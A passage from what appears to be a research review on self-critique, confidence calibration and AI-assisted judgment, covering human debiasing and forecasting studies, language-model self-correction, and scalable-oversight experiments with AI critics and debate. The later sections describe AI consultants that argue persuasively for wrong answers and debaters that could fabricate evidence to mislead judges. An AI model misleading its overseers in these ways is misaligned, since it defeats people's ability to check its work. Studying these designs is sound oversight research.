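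Among 108 untrained students, 72.2% made the mistake of racing, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. So the training may have changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, while most still got it wrong. In relative terms the fall was 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match its own figures. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any transfer.)

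The evidence that this effect lasted is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Of the 125 students who had played the game within the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups. But the 57 students who had played earlier also did not clearly differ from the untrained students, since chance could easily produce the 9-point gap between them in groups of this size.

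Students chose their own training sessions, so the groups were not random, and the trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for those scores and for grades, and when they compared only students who had trained within a day or so before or after the case. These checks make it less likely that the effect arose because better students signed up earlier.

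In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. Students who had learned to criticise their own view would probably have raised more objections, so the training may instead have taught them to discount weak supporting arguments. They may also have written the explanations to justify a decision they had already made.

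A more serious problem is that the cautious decision was also the right one, so training that made people more cautious about everything would have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the effect remained after adjusting for this. Sellier and colleagues take this as evidence against general caution. However, a student can be very confident that withdrawing is the safe choice, so confidence is a poor measure of caution. A second case in which the team should race would have been a better test.

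Korteling and colleagues object that students may only have learned a trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, without changing how they think in general. Such a trick would still be useful to safety reviewers if they reliably used it on every argument and it cast doubt on bad arguments more often than good ones.

### The Good Judgment Project

The strongest evidence that short training can improve judgment for months comes from geopolitical forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to receive training. The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge (Mellers, Stone and colleagues,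 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*), so they resemble safety researchers more than most experimental participants do.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. Training took about 45 minutes. One version, probability training, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. The other, scenario training, taught them to imagine more possible futures and to make the probabilities of rival outcomes add up to 100%. The project combined the two versions in the second year.

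The table gives average Brier scores for people who forecast alone. The project used the doubled form of the score, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

| Tournament year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

In every year, trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones both at the start of the tournament and at the end, about nine months later. Nine months is much longer than the follow-ups in the debiasing experiments, and the questions were about real events. These results do not show that the effect of a single session lasts four years, because the project revised the training each year and forecasters could reopen the material whenever they liked.

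Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved both calibration and discrimination in both years, with stronger statistical evidence for discrimination. Trained forecasters therefore did more than lower every estimate by the same amount. Few of the prompts in earlier experiments achieved this.

It is hard to know how much self-critique contributed. Scenario training was the closest to it, asking forecasters to challenge their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. In the first year, it improved the scores of people working alone by 11%, about the same as probability training. In a wider analysis that included people working in teams, Mellers and colleagues found that probability training worked better. Scenario training also taught people to make their probabilities add up, and in the tribe experiment, making probabilities add up reduced the intelligence analysts' errors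 without any self-critique.

In the final year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when they drew on the frequency of similar events (the base rate) and less accurate when they drew on other perspectives. People may have sought out other perspectives mainly when a question was difficult, so the lower accuracy is not good evidence that doing so is harmful. The results do suggest that base rates were the most useful part of the training.

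Practice and feedback also make it hard to isolate the effect of self-critique. Forecasters could update their predictions as often as they liked, and they saw their own scores and those of the leaders. The untrained group had the same feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Experience alone didn't make forecasters who returned for another year score significantly better than newcomers. But the training may have needed feedback to work, since feedback could have shown people when they had picked a misleading comparison. The games and the calibration course also combined self-critique with feedback and practice. Separating their effects would take an experiment that gave some people self-critique, some feedback, some both and some neither, and tested them all months later.

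Working in a team helped more than training did. In the first year, during the middle weeks of a question, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40. Probability training lowered this to 0.36, and working in a team without training lowered it to 0.33. Team members shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning, so some of the benefit may have come from teammates' criticism.

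### When there is no feedback

People who judge claims about future AI systems rarely find out whether they were right, so they can't correct their confidence the way trainees do. Feedback on other subjects may not help them much. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Years of daily feedback has evidently not taught them a general sense of how much they know.

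Without clear scores, people may also learn the wrong lessons from the few mistakes they hear about. Intelligence analysts often make forecasts too vague to score. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, analysts who were recently criticized for missing a threat become more inclined to see one, while those who recently raised a false alarm become more inclined to dismiss the next threat. Safety reviewers could overcorrect in the same way after each widely reported incident.

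Base rates are also less useful for unprecedented systems and can mislead people about rare events. One tournament question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical frequency, and lowered their estimates as months passed without such a death. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The low estimates may still have been reasonable, but many safety arguments concern rare disasters, and a good average score on ordinary political questions is little evidence that someone can judge such arguments.

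Some habits can carry over without feedback. The business students who had played the game made better decisions on the racing case, even though no student got feedback on it before deciding. A reviewer might similarly keep looking for evidence against a safety argument long after a course has ended. The calibration course, however, seems to have reduced confidence in general, which helps only people who are overconfident about the subject in question.

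Safety teams could have researchers practice predicting results that will arrive within weeks, such as whether a planned experiment will replicate an earlier finding. This practice would be close to their actual work, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that some of the benefit might carry over to related tasks. A team could test this by training people on one kind of experiment and scoring them on another. Meanwhile, a prompt on the review form is a safer choice than a one-off course, because reviewers don't have to remember it.

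## AI models criticising their own answers

A developer can attach a self-critique prompt to every question an AI model answers, whereas a person trained in self-critique may stop using it after a few weeks. Experiments on models are also often easier to interpret than those on people, because researchers can ask a model the same thousand questions with and without the prompt. Nearly all of these experiments use language models, which are AI systems that generate text.

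### Measuring a model's confidence

The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence in its answer as a percentage, such as "80%". This can be used with any model, but the figures can be almost meaningless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models stated nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Researchers can also use the model's internal calculations. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Researchers ask it whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

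confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, confidence is 75%. AI companies often keep these probabilities private, however.

Another option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten would mean 70% confidence. This takes more compute, and a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will score 100%.

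Most of the studies report expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size. The reviewer in the first section, who gave 80% to ten arguments of which six were sound, has a calibration error of 20 points. For discrimination, the studies usually report the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. That reviewer scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

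### The self-critique loop

In the usual loop, the model first answers the question. Researchers then prompt it to review its answer and report any problems, and prompt it a third time to answer again using that criticism. If they are studying calibration, they then have the model state its confidence in the final answer.

Self-critique can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. After critiquing its answers, it corrects 20% of the 30 wrong ones, a gain of 6, and abandons 10% of the 70 right ones, a loss of 7. Accuracy falls to 69%, even though the model was twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so its critique must be more selective to improve accuracy.

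Early models changed too many correct answers when asked to criticise and revise their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of critique and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in those questions often looked relevant, so a prompt to find fault with the first choice may have pushed the model towards one of them. The GPT-4 results come from only 200 questions, but accuracy also fell for the two other models in the study.

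Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-critique. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Someone reviewing a safety argument has no answer key, so they can't use it to decide when to stop.

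A critique also gives the model extra attempts at the question, which may help regardless of what the critique contains. When several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, they solved 83.0% of the maths problems, using nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

### What newer models do

Results have improved since 2023, mostly on tasks where a model can check its own work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested the self-critique loop on five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The largest gains came on a logic puzzle in which the model must set many variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and on average self-critique removed about two-thirds of the models' errors. No model changed a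 right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, are much harder to check. Accuracy rose by between 1.2 and 7.0 percentage points, but the models also abandoned many right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% right at first and abandoned more than three-quarters of those answers. It still finished at 13.5% because it corrected slightly more answers than it abandoned. A model with such low accuracy may largely be guessing again. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, abandoned 27% of its right answers for a net gain of 1.2 points.

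Stav and colleagues also had AI models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each task in a reasoning test. Self-critique helped more on tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with a majority vote over the same number of answers, so the gains could come partly from having a second attempt.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often reconsider their answers without being asked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of the time, reconsidering left the answer unchanged. For most models, it turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 2% of the time. It took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.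 The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

Models are better at catching mistakes while working towards an answer than after giving one. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning, and the models often corrected them before finishing. Kang and colleagues got a compatible result when they trained two models on worked solutions. Training on solutions with more reconsidering raised accuracy by about 4 points more than training on solutions with little, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. A developer may therefore get more from a model that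 looks for objections while forming a judgment than from one that reviews a finished judgment.

### Confidence after self-critique

The most direct test of whether self-critique reduces overconfidence had discouraging results. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told four models to look for gaps and ambiguities in their reasoning, then revise their answers and stated confidence, repeating this up to five times. On average, calibration and discrimination got worse on factual questions and improved only marginally on maths, with no notable gain in accuracy. Over successive rounds, the Llama model became less confident and the Qwen model more confident, whatever the subject. This looks more like a general drift in confidence than a response to particular flaws.

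Training worked better than prompting. The researchers had GPT-4o compare a model's reasoning with a reference solution and explain why the model's confidence was too high or too low, then trained the model on these explanations. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, this reduced a small Qwen model's calibration error from 22.6 points to 17.9 and raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 69.0%. But the explanations relied on reference solutions, so the model learned from feedback as well as from criticism.

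In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the answer fixed to separate confidence from accuracy. They gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, which looked for flaws and restated the confidence. A neutral prompt slightly increased the average calibration error, while prompts that explicitly asked for flaws reduced it. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-calibrated model at the start, became more overconfident, and the share of answers to which it gave 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

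The improvement in o3-mini and R1 was largest on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that models often get wrong. A general drop in confidence would also help most there. The study does not report discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), so it can't show whether the models found real flaws or simply became more cautious.

A fresh copy of a model may still be a better critic than a model reviewing its own answer in the same conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user, largely regardless of whether the answer was right. A developer could easily avoid this effect by presenting every argument as somebody else's.

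### When longer reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. To find out why, they had another model edit one reasoning model's work on trivia questions. When the editor cut the alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, calibration error rose from 4.2 points to 16.1 and discrimination fell from 78% to 73%. Cutting only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the error to just 6.3 points. The model evidently benefited more from exploring other answers than from thinking about how sure to be. (Some of the damage is unsurprising, since anyone who sees only the supporting evidence should be more confident.)

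Longer reasoning does not always help, though. Yoon and colleagues made models keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when they were about to finish, and this did not reliably improve calibration. Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on graduate-level science questions, but made models more confident on questions they got wrong however long they reasoned. On those questions, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The extra reasoning may add arguments for the same wrong answer, much as people became more confident in an outcome after explaining how it could happen.

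### Arguing for the opposite answer

Researchers have copied the consider-the-opposite technique fairly closely. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024), a model has to argue for each possible answer, including those it would not have chosen. The aim was to improve accuracy, so the method is weak evidence about calibration. In *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2024), a model revises its confidence after seeing an opposing argument and the number of other AI agents that disagreed. That number is new information, like the friend's opinion in the experiment with car experts, so any benefit may not come from considering the opposite.

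Models can also give too much weight to opposing advice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares models' confidence with that of an ideal reasoner, using a score that is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Models that saw their own earlier answer and neutral advice scored 0.14. When the advice favoured the other answer, the score was −0.25. A prompt that supplies a strong objection to every safety argument could therefore replace overconfidence with greater underconfidence.

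Identifying fallacies in short arguments is a little closer to reviewing safety arguments. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) reports that a method combining counterarguments, explanations and an analysis of the arguer's goal produced better calibration than a basic prompt.

### Rating rival answers

The most successful machine version of self-critique never asks the model what is wrong with its answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had models write rival answers to a question and rate each one separately. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, the researchers scale them down:

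adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / total confidence in all the answers

They give the example of a model that knows little about a person and is 60% confident that he was born in 1980, but also 60% confident, when asked separately, that he was born in 1990. Suppose it gives 1985 a rating of 40% as well. The total is 160%, so the adjusted confidence in 1980 is

60 / 160 = 37.5%

If the total is below 100%, the original figure does not change. For example, a model that gives 90% to 1980 and 3% to each rival keeps its 90%. In the full method, the researchers average the adjusted figure with the rate of agreement among repeated answers. If two out of five repeated answers were 1980, the final confidence would be the average of 37.5% and 40%, or about 39%.

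Sieck and colleagues used almost the same arithmetic on people's ratings. Rating the answers separately is important because a model that sees them all together can make its ratings add up to 100% without being any better informed.

The table compares this method with self-critique and with a third method, which Yoon and colleagues tried on ordinary models. They gave the model three worked examples of how to explore alternatives before answering. Each row gives results before and after a method was applied.

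| Method | Model and questions | Correct (%) | Calibration error (points) | Discrimination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique (Zong) | Qwen2.5-7B, factual comparisons | 69.7 → 68.4 | 19.5 → 23.8 | 63 → 63 |
| Self-critique (Zong) | Qwen2.5-7B, several-fact questions | 65.1 → 62.9 | 22.6 → 23.8 | 61 → 60 |
| Self-critique (Zong) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 65.1 → 65.1 | 48.0 → 51.6 | 27 → 27 |
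| Examples of exploring alternatives (Yoon) | Qwen2.5-32B, trivia | 70.9 → 70.9 | 13.5 → 9.1 | 71 → 78 |
| Examples of exploring alternatives (Yoon) | GLM-4-32B, trivia | 78.3 → 80.0 | 15.0 → 2.9 | 63 → 80 |
| Rival answers (Wang) | Qwen3-8B, trivia | same answers | 24.0 → 17.1 | 82 → 85 |
| Rival answers (Wang) | GPT-4.1, obscure facts | same answers | 54.7 → 16.4 | 64 → 73 |
| Rival answers and repeated answers (Wang) | GPT-4.1, obscure facts | same answers | 54.7 → 8.9 | 64 → 79 |

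(The DeepSeek model's 27% means that it was usually surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones.)

Having a model rate rival answers improved discrimination as well as calibration, which few of the human techniques did. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the ratings tended to add up to a higher total on questions it had got wrong. Scaling the total down therefore tends to lower confidence most on those questions. Some of the improvement also came from repeated answers, since agreement among GPT-4.1's repeated answers gave a discrimination of 75% without any rivals.

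When a model's token probabilities are private, developers can use a version that combines stated percentages with agreement among repeated answers, but its results are weaker. With GPT-4.1, this version reduced calibration error to 16.1 points, but its discrimination was 61%, slightly below the 63% from asking for several guesses with a confidence for each. Its Brier score was 0.251, about the same as answering 50% every time. It worked better with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 70% discrimination, compared with 57% from asking for several guesses.

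The rival answers also have to be incompatible with the original answer and with each other. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a separate model to discount those that overlapped. Without this step, rating rivals increased Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 24.0 to 35.8 points. Unlike birth years, the ways a safety argument might fail often don't exclude each other. For example, a test could be too easy and also cover the wrong behaviour.

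### Judgments that are harder to check

Most of this evidence comes from trivia, maths and puzzles. Forecasting is closer to judging a research proposal, because nobody can look up the answer at the time. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions about events after their training data ended, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Several were direct copies of the human techniques:

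| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 points |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 points |
| List sources of uncertainty | −0.005 | 14.2 points |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 points |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 points |
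| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.21 and 0.23. In the main analysis, only the Bayesian prompt and one other had a significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. In a simpler analysis, starting with base rates significantly improved forecasts. Base rates also seemed to be the most useful part of the Good Judgment Project's training. The premortem had no significant effect in either analysis after correcting for the number of prompts. In a second experiment that also included two reasoning models, no combination of prompts clearly helped.

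The premortem and self-critique prompts also made the models more decisive, moving their forecasts further from 50%. In most experiments on people, premortems lowered confidence. A technique that makes people more cautious may therefore have the opposite effect on a model, so a developer would have to test it on the model they planned to use.

Longer reasoning made models more overconfident on another task involving expert judgment. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%. Some searches may have found the experts' published verdicts, but the size of the gap suggests that access to the underlying test results would help a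 model review a safety argument more than longer reasoning would.

Judging scientific evidence is even closer to safety review. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models estimated how likely a hypothesis was as evidence accumulated. Several were underconfident, so a prompt designed to lower confidence could have made them worse. Prompting modestly improved calibration but harmed discrimination, the ability to tell which hypotheses deserve higher probabilities. Training had a similar limitation, since a trained model still used the right range of probabilities on an unfamiliar subject but lost much of its discrimination. A developer would need discrimination to choose between safety arguments.

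None of these studies tested whether models give better verdicts on safety proposals or safety arguments after criticising their own first verdicts. Most of the models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Researchers could begin with a check that requires no answer key. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes debates in which only one side could win but both models' confidence rose. If each model puts its chances above 50%, at least one must be overconfident. Similarly, a developer could ask a model in separate conversations how likely a safety argument is to hold and how likely it is to fail. If the answers are 80% and 60%, they add up to more than 100%, so the model's confidence is unreliable for that argument, though the developer can't tell which figure is further from the truth.

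## AI critics that help people judge

A developer can also show a model's criticism to a person and let them make the judgment. Researchers have tested two main designs. In the first, an AI critic lists the faults in an answer, a computer program or a plan for a human judge. In the second, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which is right. Most of this work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

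Like considering the opposite, both designs make judges face the case against their first impression, but the judges don't have to come up with the reasons themselves. That could help people who have run out of objections, as the litigators probably had. It also spares judges from arguing against an answer they have just chosen, which many people in the 1980 experiments found hard.

The disadvantage is that the judge has to work out whether an objection is true. People usually understand the objections they think of themselves, but a critic may rely on something the judge knows nothing about. A model told to look for faults may also report them in sound work.

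Four of the ten safety arguments in the first section are unsound. If a critic raises a serious objection to 90% of unsound arguments and 60% of sound ones, it will object on average to 3.6 of each, so an argument that draws an objection has a 50% chance of being unsound, up from 40%. A second critic that objects to only 50% of unsound arguments but just 5% of sound ones will object on average to 2 unsound arguments and 0.3 sound ones, so its objections raise the chance to 87%. The first critic catches nearly twice as many unsound arguments, but a reviewer who trusts it will also doubt most of the sound ones. Researchers can tell these critics apart only by testing them on sound work as well as flawed work, which some of the best-known experiments did not do.

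### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. Reviewers saw a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question. They listed as many faults as they could and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The model had to produce criticisms even when a summary was perfect, but reviewers also saw its estimate of how helpful each criticism was.

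Reviewers with the critic found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time, though most of the extra faults were minor. For model-written summaries, the share in which reviewers found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Taken alone, these figures could reflect general doubt, because reading eight criticisms may just make a reviewer harsher.

To test whether the critic led people to real flaws, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the others, so the critic did not make criticisms noticeably less reliable. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per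 summary rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

A less well-known part of the study tested discrimination more directly. The researchers first had people choose the better of two summaries, and used the combined judgments of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Criticisms written by humans made the choices significantly more accurate. Criticisms written by the model produced a small improvement that chance could explain. The team dropped this task because it needed too much data and moved to fault-finding, partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily. (The standard was also a little unfair to the critic, which got no credit for a flaw that all five people had missed.)

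Saunders and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes detect flaws in a summary without being able to explain them. They gave it pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. Comparing the model's direct estimates of whether each summary had flaws identified the honest one more often than comparing the strength of its best criticism of each. A developer could therefore ask a critic for the probability that a piece of work is flawed as well as a list of its flaws. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that a model may base such estimates on superficial clues, such as a careless writer's style.

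### Code critics and invented bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the same code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind that contractors ranked highly. The contractors could recognise a good critique more easily because they knew where the bugs were.

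CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

It also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this balance. They generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

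score = predicted quality + bonus × number of problems listed

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers say they don't know which setting is best. For a safety reviewer, the best setting would depend on how long it takes to check a false objection and how much harm a missed flaw could do.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than the reviews by contractors working alone, so they removed only some of the model's mistakes.

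All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the results can't show how the critic affects people's confidence in sound code. The closest evidence comes from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated answers previously judged flawless that poorly only 6% of the time.

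The critic may have picked out worse answers, revealed faults that people would have missed, or led contractors to give harsher ratings. The comparison can't separate these explanations. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor did not think the answer deserved a much lower rating, so most of the critic's warnings were either false or minor.

### How often critics object to sound work

More recent tests include sound material. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that make recommendations notice a faulty premise in a user's request. It gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the premise was faulty. The models objected to 49.5% of the faulty requests and 0.55% of the sound ones. Suppose a critic performed this well on a set of arguments, 40% of which were unsound. An argument it objected to would have a 98% chance of being unsound, but one it did not object to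 would still have a 25% chance, so a reviewer could not treat a lack of objections as approval.

This is good discrimination, but on a fairly simple task. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which includes images, models that detected more errors could also raise more false alarms, much as CriticGPT did. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), only 78.4% of GPT-5.4's confident refutations of proposed answers were right, and the rest rejected correct answers. The critic was given the problem and the answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it effectively had to solve the problem again. A critic of a safety argument would probably do better with the full argument and the underlying evidence than with the conclusion alone.

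Objections that experimenters count as false alarms can be correct. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations in scientific papers and scores it against human-written lists of limitations. The researchers examined 100 of its criticisms that matched nothing on those lists and judged only 13 to be factually wrong. Another 20 repeated limitations that the criticized paper had already stated, 27 were plausible, and 40 identified a real limitation in more detail than the list did. An experiment that counts every unplanned objection as a false alarm would therefore make this critic look much worse than it is.

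True objections can still mislead a reviewer. Every research paper has limitations, and a long list of them doesn't show whether the paper's main conclusion is wrong. A reviewer who lowers their confidence a little for each true objection could end up doubting sound and unsound work equally. It may help to ask the critic which objection would overturn the conclusion if correct, and what evidence would show whether it is.

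### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side would tend to win. The judge would only need to recognise a flaw in an argument once the other side had pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, which the models debated for three rounds. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered questions about it.

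| Help given to the judge | Correct, human judges | Correct, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

For comparison, people who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right.

Human judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and their Brier scores were lower. They were underconfident after debates, while the AI judges were overconfident. In debates without questions from the judge, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. The overall accuracy implies that about 77% of the less confident judgments were right. A developer could rely on the confident judgments and send the others for further review.

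An AI adviser may be persuasive and wrong. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate in consultancy, because wrong consultants gained more from it than right ones, but more accurate in debate. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Failure to extract such evidence contributed to 74% of human judges' errors in consultancy. In debate, the most common problem was that the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly, which happened in 67% of the errors.

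Debate also needed trustworthy evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different plot for the story. The experimenters' software marked each quotation that really appeared in the text, and AI judges did worse when the debaters could not use quotations. The nearest equivalent for a safety argument might be test records that neither side can alter.

The debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they had read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined what happens without that advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, and it made the strongest judge less accurate.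 When a task included a text, judges did best by reading it themselves. A reviewer who can examine a developer's test results should probably do so before reading arguments about them.

Consultancy may be too weak a comparison, since few developers would knowingly use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but the judge found it just as convincing when it was wrong. Adding an opponent helped the judge reject wrong answers much more often, though the judge also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

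Some of the benefit may come from the opponent's opening objection, in which case a simple critic would do almost as well as a full debate. To test this, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes one condition in which the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening statement, and another in which the judge also sees the later exchange.

### Debate about contested claims

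Safety reviewers often have a view before they start, unlike people judging questions about the plot of a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each person gave a verdict and a confidence level before and after either a debate or a consultancy. Both used GPT-4o, which had sources to cite.

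Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Their final Brier score was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score and much better than the consultancy score. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

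The published figures also show how often judges changed their minds when they were right and when they were wrong:

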